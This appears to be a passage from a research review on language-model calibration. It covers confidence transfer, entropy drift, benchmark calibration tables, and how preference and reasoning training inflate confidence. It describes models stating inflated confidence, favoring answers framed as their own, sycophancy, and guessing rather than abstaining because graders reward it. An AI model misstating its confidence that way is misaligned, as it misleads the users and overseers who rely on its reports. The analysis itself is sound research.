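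On other kinds of questions, the 52-billion-parameter model kept some of its discrimination but little of its calibration. The table compares a version trained only on trivia with one trained on trivia, arithmetic, missing-word and programming questions. Neither was trained on grade-school math.

| Test | Trivia only: AUROC | Trivia only: Brier | Four tasks: AUROC | Four tasks: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
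| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing words | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Grade-school math | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The gap is clearest on arithmetic. After training only on trivia, the model was very good at ranking arithmetic problems by whether it could solve them, but its Brier score was over four times as high as it was after training on arithmetic too. On the missing-word task, the trivia-trained model predicted that it would fail almost every question. Its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have received for predicting a 50% chance of success every time.

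Larger models generally transferred better to new subjects, in both discrimination and calibration, but size did not close the gap with familiar ones. More varied training did not reliably close it either. On grade-school math, it improved both scores, but the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. The network's confidence estimates therefore did not stay reliably calibrated on new subjects.

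### Long passages

Kadavath and colleagues tested judgments about one answer at a time. Over long passages, scale helps much less. Cao and colleagues studied *entropy calibration*, which compares how unpredictable a model's own text is with how well the model predicts human text:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \hat p}\bigl[-\ln \hat p(y)\bigr]}_{\text{entropy}} \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}\bigl[-\ln \hat p(y)\bigr]}_{\text{loss on human text}}$$

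Here $\hat p$ is the model's distribution over texts and $p^*$ the human one. The entropy is the loss the model would have if text followed the model's own probabilities, so comparing it with the actual loss is like comparing confidence with accuracy. At the start of a passage, a base model's entropy and loss are nearly equal. As the passage grows longer, the loss on human text stays flat or falls slightly, but the entropy of each new token in the model's own text keeps rising. In this sense the model becomes underconfident, and its writing gradually becomes incoherent.

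The drift arises because a model uses its own earlier output as context. If it produces a token that was rare in its training data, every later prediction is based on unfamiliar context. Cao and colleagues built a simple model in which the text derails as soon as it contains a token that appeared only once in training. In this model, the effect of scale on drift depends on how fast such tokens become rarer as the training set grows.

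Suppose the *i*-th most common token has a probability proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. This is a power law, and a smaller α means a heavier tail of rare tokens. In a training set of *m* tokens, a given token will probably turn up if its probability is above about 1/*m*, which holds for roughly the first $m^{1/\alpha}$ tokens. A fixed fraction of these will appear exactly once. The chance of producing one of them at any step is therefore proportional to

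$$\frac{m^{1/\alpha}}{m} = m^{1/\alpha - 1}.$$

With α = 1.5, the exponent is −1/3, and a thousand times more data makes derailment ten times rarer. With α = 1.1, the exponent is −0.09, and the same gain takes about 10¹¹ times more data. At α = 1, the exponent is zero, because more data adds examples of the old rare tokens but also brings in new rare ones about as fast. Ordinary text is close to this case. Cao and colleagues measured α at 0.92 for Wikipedia passages and 1.11 for amateur stories, against 1.5 for solutions to programming contests. They suppose that ideas in text follow a similar law, so that a larger model always picks up new concepts that have appeared only once in its training data.

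They then measured the error in four families of base models with up to about 70 billion parameters, using 5,000 passages from each source. In the older families, Llama 2 and Pythia, the error hardly changed with size on the two kinds of prose but fell on code with an exponent of about −0.2. In the newer Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the exponents were about −0.13 for prose and −0.35 for code. At those rates, the largest Qwen2.5 model (72 billion parameters) would have about half the error of the smallest (0.5 billion) on prose and less than a fifth on code. The simple model predicts an exponent of −0.10 for stories, which means a tenfold reduction in error would require 10¹⁰ times as much data.

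The link between α and the rate of improvement rests on only three datasets, and the developers of three of the four model families have not published their training data. But the near-absence of improvement on prose was measured directly, and it is consistent with the observation that small and large models need about the same temperature setting to correct the drift in entropy. Lowering the temperature makes a model worse at predicting human text. Cao and colleagues proved that a different correction could avoid this, provided another model could accurately predict how much entropy would follow each possible next token. Their procedure is too slow to use, but it shows that writing one token at a time does not make the drift unavoidable.

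### Released models and the accuracy ceiling

Most of the evidence on commercial systems concerns their stated confidence. The leaderboard that Phan and colleagues maintain for Humanity's Last Exam reports the calibration error of released models, and in November 2026 it gave one for 53 of its 55 entries. Calibration appears to improve rapidly. The ten least accurate entries, which get 3 to 6% of the questions right, have an average RMS calibration error of 83 on a scale of 100. The ten most accurate entries with a calibration figure, which get 34 to 55% right, average 44.

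Much of that fall follows arithmetically from rising accuracy, because an overconfident model's error rate caps its calibration error. The calibration error of a model that was always 100% confident would fall from 95 to 45 as its accuracy rose from 5% to 55%. RMS calibration error, unlike ECE, can in principle slightly exceed this cap, but no entry on the leaderboard does.

Dividing each calibration error by the error rate removes most of this effect. This ratio is 1 for a model that is always certain and 0 for a calibrated one. It averages 0.87 for the ten least accurate entries and 0.76 for the ten most accurate, so most of the apparent progress disappears. The remaining progress is not steady, since ten entries in between, with accuracies from 19 to 28%, average 0.68, which is better than the ten most accurate.

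| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error rate (%) | Calibration error ÷ error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 | 97.3 | 0.91 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 83 | 92.0 | 0.90 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 91.7 | 0.86 |
| o3 (high) | 20.3 | 34 | 79.7 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3 | 50 | 74.7 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 68.4 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 65.6 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 63.8 | 0.74 |
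| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 59.4 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 55.7 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 53.6 | 0.95 |
| Second-ranked entry | 46.5 | 20 | 53.5 | 0.37 |
| Top-ranked entry | 54.8 | 39 | 45.2 | 0.86 |

The top-ranked entry has half the calibration error of GLM 4.5, a much weaker model from the Chinese company Z.ai, but its calibration error is no lower relative to its error rate. A more informative comparison is between the two entries just below the top, the second-ranked entry and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. They are almost equally accurate, so the ceiling on calibration error is the same for both, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51. A model with that accuracy would get an error of 20 by stating 67% confidence in every answer, and an error of 51 by stating 97%. Models of similar capability, at least as this exam measures it, can therefore differ widely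 in calibration.

Calibration can improve unevenly even within one company's models. Accuracy rose with each OpenAI model from GPT-4o through o1, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro. Calibration error fell steeply with o3, rose again with GPT-5, and was still higher with GPT-5.4 Pro than with o3. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had slightly higher accuracy than Opus 4.6, but also slightly higher calibration error.

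#### What improved in o3

Researchers at Scale AI, which produced the exam with the Center for AI Safety, examined the source of the drop at o3 in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The older o1's average stated confidence was 93%, and its accuracy was 8%. For the newer o3, the figures were 55% and 20%. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore narrowed by 50 points, 38 of which came from lower confidence.

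A model that is mostly wrong can become better calibrated by lowering its confidence, even if its confidence is no higher on right answers than on wrong ones. To test for this, Han and colleagues replaced every confidence with a random number between 0 and 100 and left the answers unchanged. o3's calibration error was 34 with its own confidences and 36 with the random ones, not a significant difference. The other three models had much higher calibration error with their own confidences than with random ones. When Han and colleagues sorted o3's answers by stated confidence, they saw no strong relationship between confidence and accuracy.

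They then tested the reverse case, the grade-school problems of GSM8K, where all four models were right about 96 or 97% of the time. There o3's calibration error was 24, because it stated only 84% confidence on average, while o1 stated 100% and had an error of 4. Asking the models to explain their confidence cut o3's error to 9, although o3 did not supply the explanations. Its confidence responded to difficulty to some extent, averaging 29 points higher on these easy problems than on the exam, but its accuracy was 76 points higher.

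The random test gives a second yardstick for the current leaders. If confidence is uniformly random and accuracy is *a*, the RMS calibration error should be

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12} + \bigl(a - \tfrac12\bigr)^2},$$

which is about 29 points for any accuracy near 50%. (Han and colleagues' measured baselines were 4 to 6 points below this formula.) The top-ranked entry, at 39, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at 51, would both have scored better with random numbers. The second-ranked entry, at 20, beats them. That alone does not show that it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, since a model that always stated 67% would do equally well.

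#### Two objections to the exam

The questions behind these figures were screened against the leading models of the time, and only about 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions survived. Later models were not used in the screening, so the questions still tend to mislead them as language models but were not selected for their particular mistakes. Some of the decline in calibration error since GPT-4o therefore reflects this difference in selection, which further weakens the case for real improvement. However, selection cannot explain why two later models with the same accuracy differ by 31 points in calibration error.

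Wrong answer keys distort the results in the opposite direction, and the distortion grows with capability. The research group FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and Phan and colleagues partly replicated the finding. If 10% of all keys were wrong, a model that was always right and always certain would have a measured accuracy of 90%, a calibration error of 10, and a ratio of 1, the worst in the table. The corrections in *HLE-Verified* lowered GPT-5.2's calibration error by 9 points, so the strongest models are probably better calibrated than measured, though not by enough to bring an error of 51 near zero.

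Accuracy may also be a poor measure of capability. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) objects that developers optimize their models for leaderboards. A model trained that way could become more accurate on leaderboard questions without gaining any general ability to judge its own answers.

### Wrong answers and abstentions

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026 by a company that tests AI models independently, asks factual questions about subjects such as law, health, business and software. A right answer adds to the net score, a wrong one subtracts from it, and a refusal costs nothing. If *c* is the percentage of questions a model gets right and *w* the percentage it gets wrong,

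$$\text{net score} = c - w, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{w}{100 - c}.$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including refusals and partial answers. Under this scoring, a calibrated model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at its maximum reasoning setting, has the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score is 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and had a hallucination rate of about 69%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and gave no full answer to more than a third. Excluding refusals and partial answers, Gemini 4 Carbon was right about 93% of the time and Claude Fable 5.1 about 76%.

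Claude Fable 5.1's hallucination rate cannot establish that the model is overconfident. A perfectly calibrated model that was 75% sure of every answer would be right to attempt them all, and it would have a net score of 50 and a hallucination rate of 100%. Answering lowered Claude Fable 5.1's score only if there was some identifiable group of questions on which it was right less than half the time, and its overall totals do not show whether there was.

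The rankings do show that knowing more answers and declining to guess are separate abilities. The three most accurate configurations on the benchmark are all Claude models, and none of them is among the three with the lowest hallucination rates. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, because Artificial Analysis ranks three other models highest by net score and the lowest of those scored 46. A model can reach a low hallucination rate by declining to answer nearly every question it is unsure of, including many it would have got right.

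## What does preference training do to calibration?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published calibration plots for the model before and after post-training. Both plots cover the same subset of MMLU and treat the token probability of each lettered option as the model's confidence in it. The base model's points lay almost on the diagonal, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints the plots as a comparison before and after reinforcement learning. But post-training usually includes supervised fine-tuning as well, so the plots don't show how much of the change came from reinforcement learning.

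*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) offers a benign explanation for the loss of calibration, but it doesn't explain the GPT-4 plots. If a calibrated base model must produce some falsehoods, training that removes them should reduce calibration. This argument concerns freely generated text, as the paper notes, but the GPT-4 plots come from a multiple-choice test, where a model can pick the best option and still give it an accurate probability.

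### How a reward turns 60% into 92%

In RLHF, developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model, π the model in training, *r* the reward and β the strength of the penalty, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The model that does this best is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

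where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this back turns the objective into $\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is highest when π equals π\*. DPO aims at the same solution.

Suppose the starting model gives answer A 60% and answer B 40%, the reward model scores A higher by 1, and β is 0.5. The odds of A rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × *e*² ≈ 11, or a probability of 92%. If A is right on 60% of such questions, the model was calibrated before and is now overconfident by 32 points, though it has learned no new fact about the question.

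The formula looks like Bayes' rule, in which new evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio. The factor of 7.4 would be justified if the reward model favored the right answer 88% of the time, independently of the language model's own errors. But the factor depends on β, which developers set to limit drift, and nothing in the objective ties β to the reward model's reliability. Halving β to 0.25 raises the factor to 55, which would be justified only if the reward model were right 98% of the time.

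Even a perfect reward for correctness pushes a model towards certainty. Suppose that, on a set of similar questions, the right answer is A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. A model that gives A and B in those proportions is right on 52% of the questions, while one that always answers A is right on 60%. Always giving the most likely answer therefore earns the highest expected reward, and only the penalty for diverging from the original model preserves some of the spread in its answers.

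Whether this sharpening destroys information depends on what the reward follows. If it rises in proportion to the base model's own log probabilities, $r = s \ln \pi_0$, the result is

$$\pi^* \propto \pi_0^{\,1 + s/\beta}.$$

When preference training multiplies every log-odds by the same factor, temperature scaling can undo the change. But the reward gap between answers may also vary from question to question for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as style. For example, an answer with a probability of 60% and a reward gap of 1 rises to 92%, while a 90% answer with no gap stays at 90%. The answer that was less likely before training now has the higher probability, and no single temperature can restore the original order.

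### Rewards for stating high confidence

A reward model can also directly affect the confidence a language model states. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with one answer labeled as better. They made two copies of the same answer and added a random confidence score of 7 to 10 out of 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. A prompt explained the scale. They recorded which copy the reward model scored higher.

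ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3, preferred the high-confidence copy for 97% of the better answers, which is reasonable, but also for 87% of the worse answers. Without any confidence scores, ArmoRM picked the better answer of a pair 92% of the time. This fell to 41% when the better answer had a low confidence score and the worse one had a high score.

The bias was much weaker in Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, which can serve as a reward model. It preferred the high-confidence copy about 60% of the time for both better and worse answers. The experiment tested numbers placed after an answer, so it doesn't directly measure a preference for confident prose. It also doesn't explain where the bias comes from, because ordinary preference data rarely contain such numbers.

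Training results in an earlier version of the paper, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), show when the bias matters. The experiment applied proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm, to a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. One run used ordinary prompts. Another asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts, so the unmodified reward model scored the stated confidence along with the answer. The table gives the calibration of stated confidence on SciQ (science questions) and CommonsenseQA when the model answered without reasoning first. As before, ECE divided by the error rate is 1 for a model that is always certain.

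| Training | SciQ: ECE | SciQ: ECE ÷ error rate | SciQ: AUROC | CommonsenseQA: ECE | CommonsenseQA: ECE ÷ error rate | CommonsenseQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.093 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.208 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| PPO, ordinary prompts | 0.068 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.173 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 0.096 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.222 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

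Ordinary PPO lowered ECE on both tests, but only by about as much as the gain in accuracy would predict. When the reward model could score the stated confidence, the language model expressed almost uniform certainty, and its confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Ordinary PPO sometimes had a larger effect. Leng and colleagues also used CommonsenseQA to compare released models before and after preference training. Before training, the models gave a range of confidence scores, but after PPO or DPO they mostly gave scores near the top of the scale. In the training runs starting from a Mistral model, ordinary PPO slightly raised ECE on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and grade-school math.

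### Token probabilities, stage by stage

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tried to find which training stage harms calibration. They trained LLaMA-7B, an early open model, and after each stage measured the calibration of its token probabilities on next-word prediction, the names of people and things in Wikipedia text, and MMLU. Supervised fine-tuning on instructions generally raised ECE. Alpaca, a dataset that GPT-3 generated from 175 examples, harmed calibration more than a human-written dataset of the same size, and more passes through the data made calibration worse. RLHF on the Alpaca model made no significant difference.

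This does not necessarily contradict the argument that supervised fine-tuning preserves calibration, which depends on the examples being representative and the model not overfitting. Three passes through a small, repetitive dataset violate both conditions. On MMLU, the model was better calibrated than the base model after one pass through the human-written data, but later passes undid the gain.

Two features of the experiment weaken Zhu and colleagues' finding that RLHF does not harm calibration. To save computing power, they ran RLHF with LoRA, which trains only a small adapter. In their fine-tuning experiments, LoRA nearly eliminated the decline in calibration from further passes over the training data, so it may have protected the model during RLHF too. The model was also already overconfident when RLHF began.

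Other studies find that preference training harms calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports strong overconfidence in a Llama 3.1 model after DPO. In the Mistral comparison described earlier, only the DPO version was clearly miscalibrated. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) found that average confidence on MMLU rose at every stage of post-training in the 7-billion-parameter models it examined, whether or not accuracy also rose.

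He et al. explain this by distinguishing uncertainty about the answer from uncertainty about the format. A base model may give the letter "B" a low probability only because it expects to begin with a sentence. Worked examples in the prompt fix that without changing how the model divides its probability among the options. Post-training changes both kinds of uncertainty. Each fine-tuning example presents one answer as the only one, and each preference pair records which answer is better but not how confident to be in it.

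They tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA-13B on a task with two lettered options and measuring its calibration on MMLU. When they applied the loss only to the opening bracket of an answer such as "(B)", the model learned the format and stayed about as well calibrated as the base model given worked examples, but when they applied it to the letter, the model became overconfident. Format and answer can be separated this way only when they occupy different tokens, and they had no way to extend the method to free-form answers.

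#### Six base models and their released versions

In the most recent systematic comparison, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (June 2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense tested six open base models and their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU. They prompted each tuned model once with plain text and once with its chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns.

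On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.062 to 0.193. The chat template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 0.027.

| Model | Base: ECE | Tuned, plain text: ECE | Tuned, chat template: ECE | Base: ECE ÷ error rate | Tuned, chat template: ECE ÷ error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
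| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.12 | 1.01 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.38 | 0.96 |

The paper describes its ECE as covering all four options, but errors this large are more consistent with measuring confidence in the chosen answer only, and the last two columns are based on that reading. The larger tuned model in each family has a lower ECE, but most of the gap disappears when ECE is divided by the error rate. The difference between families is much larger. Both Gemma models are close to always certain, while the Llama models' ECE is roughly half what it would be if they were always certain.

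The average Brier score worsened from 0.153 to 0.232, even though the tuned models got more questions right. Four of the six tuned models would have scored better in chat if they had stated their overall accuracy as their confidence in every answer, while none of the base models would have. The comparison covers everything the developers did between the base model and the release, so it can't show that preference training alone caused the worse scores.

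#### What one temperature can recover

If post-training multiplies all log-odds by about the same factor, the original probabilities can be approximately recovered by dividing the log-odds by that factor. Kadavath and colleagues found evidence for this in a brief experiment with an Anthropic model after RLHF. The model looked very miscalibrated, but dividing its output scores by a single temperature, 2.5, largely fixed the problem on several tests. A model whose log-odds had grown 2.5-fold would turn a 60% into a 73%, and this division would restore the 60%. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that no temperature could correct.

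In later work on Llama-2-Chat 70B, He and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 worked fairly well overall, but that the best value differed widely between tasks. Fitting a separate temperature for each task to match the base model's probabilities improved calibration on all seven tasks they tried. Much of the damage to token probabilities is therefore a rescaling, but the amount depends on the task. A user who doesn't know which correction applies to a new question still cannot rely on the model's uncorrected probabilities.

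### Repeated samples

Sharpening token probabilities also makes a model give the same answer more often when sampled repeatedly, which raises its sampling confidence. This change is harder to reverse than the change in the token probabilities themselves. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues took ten samples per question from several preference-trained models and used the share that gave the most common answer as the confidence in that answer. GPT-4's ECE was 0.078 on trivia, 0.219 on SciQ and 0.445 on TruthfulQA. Temperature scaling reduced these errors only to 0.067, 0.165 and 0.334.

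Part of the reason is that ten samples are too few to separate high probabilities reliably. When all ten agree, the estimated probability is 100%, and it stays at 100% at any temperature. This happens about 60% of the time for an answer with a true sampling probability of 95%, and about 90% of the time for one at 99%. The samples therefore mostly lose any difference between the two that survives in the token probabilities. More samples would recover some of it, though Tian and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they took 20 from GPT-3.5.

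A comparison from July 2026 suggests that preference training can lower a model's calibration error while making its confidence less useful. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) compared Llama-3.1-70B with Nemotron, a version with further RLHF, using 16 samples for each of 200 short factual questions. Nemotron's RMS calibration error was slightly lower (0.325 against 0.365), but so was its AUROC (0.498 against 0.591). Its confidence matched its accuracy tolerably well overall, but was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

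The data are too weak to support Matta and colleagues' description of this as a collapse of discrimination. The baseline was not far above chance. If about a fifth of the 200 answers were right, each AUROC would have a standard error of roughly 0.05, so the difference could be noise. The baseline may also not be a base model, since the paper's appendix gives identical figures for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had already gone through post-training. At most, the result shows the effect of further preference training on a model that had already had some.

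### Stated confidence

The best-known contrary evidence also comes from Tian and colleagues, who asked the same models for an answer and the probability that it was right, then compared that probability with the sampling confidence. GPT-4's ECE on trivia was 0.078 with sampling confidence and 0.024 with stated confidence. Across five models and three sets of questions, stated confidence had the lower ECE in 12 of 15 cases. The exceptions were Claude 1 on SciQ and TruthfulQA and Claude 2 on SciQ.

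The advantage of stated confidence over sampling was large on trivia but often small elsewhere. On SciQ, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.201, against 0.219 for sampling. When the prompt asked for four guesses with a probability for each, the ECE of stated confidence fell to 0.056. The ranking of answers did not improve, as measured by accuracy on the answers left after discarding the least confident ones. Considering alternatives mainly made the probabilities less extreme. Temperature scaling had a similar effect on the single-guess version, cutting its ECE to 0.084. Stated confidence in these models was therefore still informative, but exaggerated.

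Tian and colleagues compared two signals within preference-trained models, so their result does not show that preference training left stated confidence intact. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared tuned models with base models, presenting each of the four MMLU options in turn and asking for the model's confidence as a percentage. The average ECE of these percentages was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned models in chat. For P(True), the average rose from 0.10 to 0.29. Three in four of the proposed answers were wrong, so the test is harsh on models that tend to agree with any proposed answer, and the figures are not comparable with those for a model's own best guess.

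The two results are compatible. After post-training, a model's stated confidence can be better calibrated than confidence estimated from repeated samples and still be worse calibrated than it was before. Stated confidence was also poorly calibrated in the base models, whose training does not directly target it.

#### Answers presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that one cause of inflated confidence is where an answer appears in the conversation. They showed each tuned model the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn. On MMLU, confidence stated as a percentage was 18 points higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's turn. Confidence stated in words, from "very low" to "very high", was 27 points higher when converted to the same scale. The pattern also appeared on grade-school math, TruthfulQA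 and a version of MMLU without listed options.

A model's preference for its own answers can be rational. If it gets 73% of questions right, the fact that it chose an answer is evidence for that answer. In the multiple-choice test, however, the experimenters presented all four options as the model's own answer, including the three wrong ones. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. On average, it added up to between 198% and 315% when the options were presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's, depending on how the experimenters asked.

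Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, should have the opposite effect and make a model more confident in the user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list it as another way that RLHF distorts confidence. Both effects may exist, since an option that simply appears in the user's turn puts less pressure on a model than a user who insists on being right.

At least one strong commercial model has the bias. GPT-5.2's stated confidence was 11 points higher for answers presented as its own, and its ECE was 9 points higher. Moving an answer into the user's turn removes part of the overconfidence without retraining, but confidence still poorly separates right answers from wrong ones. In the six open models, the confidence given to each overlapped heavily under both framings.

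## What does training for reasoning do to calibration?

In preference training, a reward model that favors confident answers can make a language model overconfident. Reasoning training usually has no such judge, because a program compares the final answer with a known solution. The standard reward, as *RL-ARC* (2026) sets it out, is

$$R(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y = y^*,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

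where *y* is the model's answer and *y*\* the known one. The formula has no term for confidence.

### Why the reward favors certainty

As the previous section showed, even a perfect reward for correctness pushes a model towards certainty. On questions where answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, a model that gives A with probability *x* has an expected reward of

$$0.6x + 0.4(1-x) = 0.4 + 0.2x.$$

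This is highest at *x* = 1, where the model's sampling confidence is 100% and its accuracy is 60%. A smaller lead for A reduces the slope but leaves the maximum at *x* = 1. At 51% against 49%, for example, the slope is 0.02 instead of 0.2. Cross-entropy, by contrast, is lowest at *x* = 0.6 in the 60% case.

A right-or-wrong reward, without a bonus for varied output, is highest when a model puts all its probability on correct chains of reasoning, which makes it certain of the final answer. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that this reward leads the model to a single correct chain, which overstates the result, since any mixture of correct chains also earns the full reward. Certainty does no harm on questions that the model can reliably solve, but they expect it to do damage on new ones. A network's output changes gradually with its input, so a model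 that is certain about one problem will be nearly certain about a similar one, even if a small change in the wording has changed the answer.

The effect on stated confidence is less clear. A model gets the same reward whether it writes "60%" or "99%" after its answer, so the reward doesn't directly make the number more or less accurate. Reasoning training can still change stated confidence, but only as a side effect.

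### Guessing and declining

The same arithmetic favors guessing over declining to answer. Under right-or-wrong grading, "I don't know" scores 0, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that declining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that refusal rates often collapse after reasoning training and that more heavily trained models attempt far more factual questions.

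A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*), a model that is right with probability *p* should answer when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, when } p > t.$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a 1-point penalty for wrong answers makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a 3-point penalty above 75%, and a 9-point penalty above 90%. Few tests penalize wrong answers this way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

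*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of this work, gives an example from SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. Errors fell in all four models, but so did accuracy, because declining can remove correct answers but cannot add any. A developer who selects models by accuracy would therefore reject the change.

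Kalai and colleagues propose printing the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can adjust to the stakes. A single threshold tests its confidence at only one point, but a range of thresholds tests all of it. Suppose declining earns *t* points, a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0, which creates the same incentive as the penalty above. Suppose also that *t* varies evenly between 0 and 1, and that the model answers whenever its confidence *c* exceeds *t*. With *y* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average score is

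$$\frac{1 + y - (y-c)^2}{2}.$$

Some newer training methods include a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, in the reward. The Brier score is the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right.

### How GRPO undoes a proper reward

Even a proper reward can produce overconfidence if the training algorithm distorts it. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, demonstrated this for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for reasoning training. Their models did not give answers that were right or wrong. They forecast the probability *q* of a yes-or-no event and received ln *q* if it happened and ln(1 − *q*) if it did not. If the event happens with frequency *p*, the expected reward changes with the forecast at the rate

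$$\frac{p}{q} - \frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which is zero exactly at *q* = *p*. Take an event with a frequency of 70% and a forecast of 70%. A slightly higher forecast gains reward at a rate of 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 when the event happens and loses it at a rate of 1/0.3 ≈ 3.33 when it does not. Weighted by 70% and 30%, the gain and the loss are both 1, so they cancel.

GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of that response. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) subtracts a baseline that a second network estimates, and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other responses. Neither divides by the standard deviation.

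All forecasts in a group face the same outcome. For large groups, Bereket and Leskovec show that the average advantage of a forecast *q* under GRPO is approximately

$$p\,\frac{\ln q - \mu_1}{\sigma_1} + (1-p)\,\frac{\ln(1-q) - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}.$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards when the event happens, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the same quantities when it does not. Without the two divisors, the formula gives the true advantage, which is highest at *q* = *p*.

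Bereket and Leskovec estimated the effect of the divisors by simulation, but a short calculation also shows it. Suppose training has already gathered the forecasts around some value *q*, with a small spread *s*. The rewards then have a spread of about *s*/*q* when the event happens and *s*/(1 − *q*) when it does not. Dividing by these spreads turns the rate of change into

$$\frac{p/q}{s/q} - \frac{(1-p)/(1-q)}{s/(1-q)} = \frac{2p-1}{s}.$$

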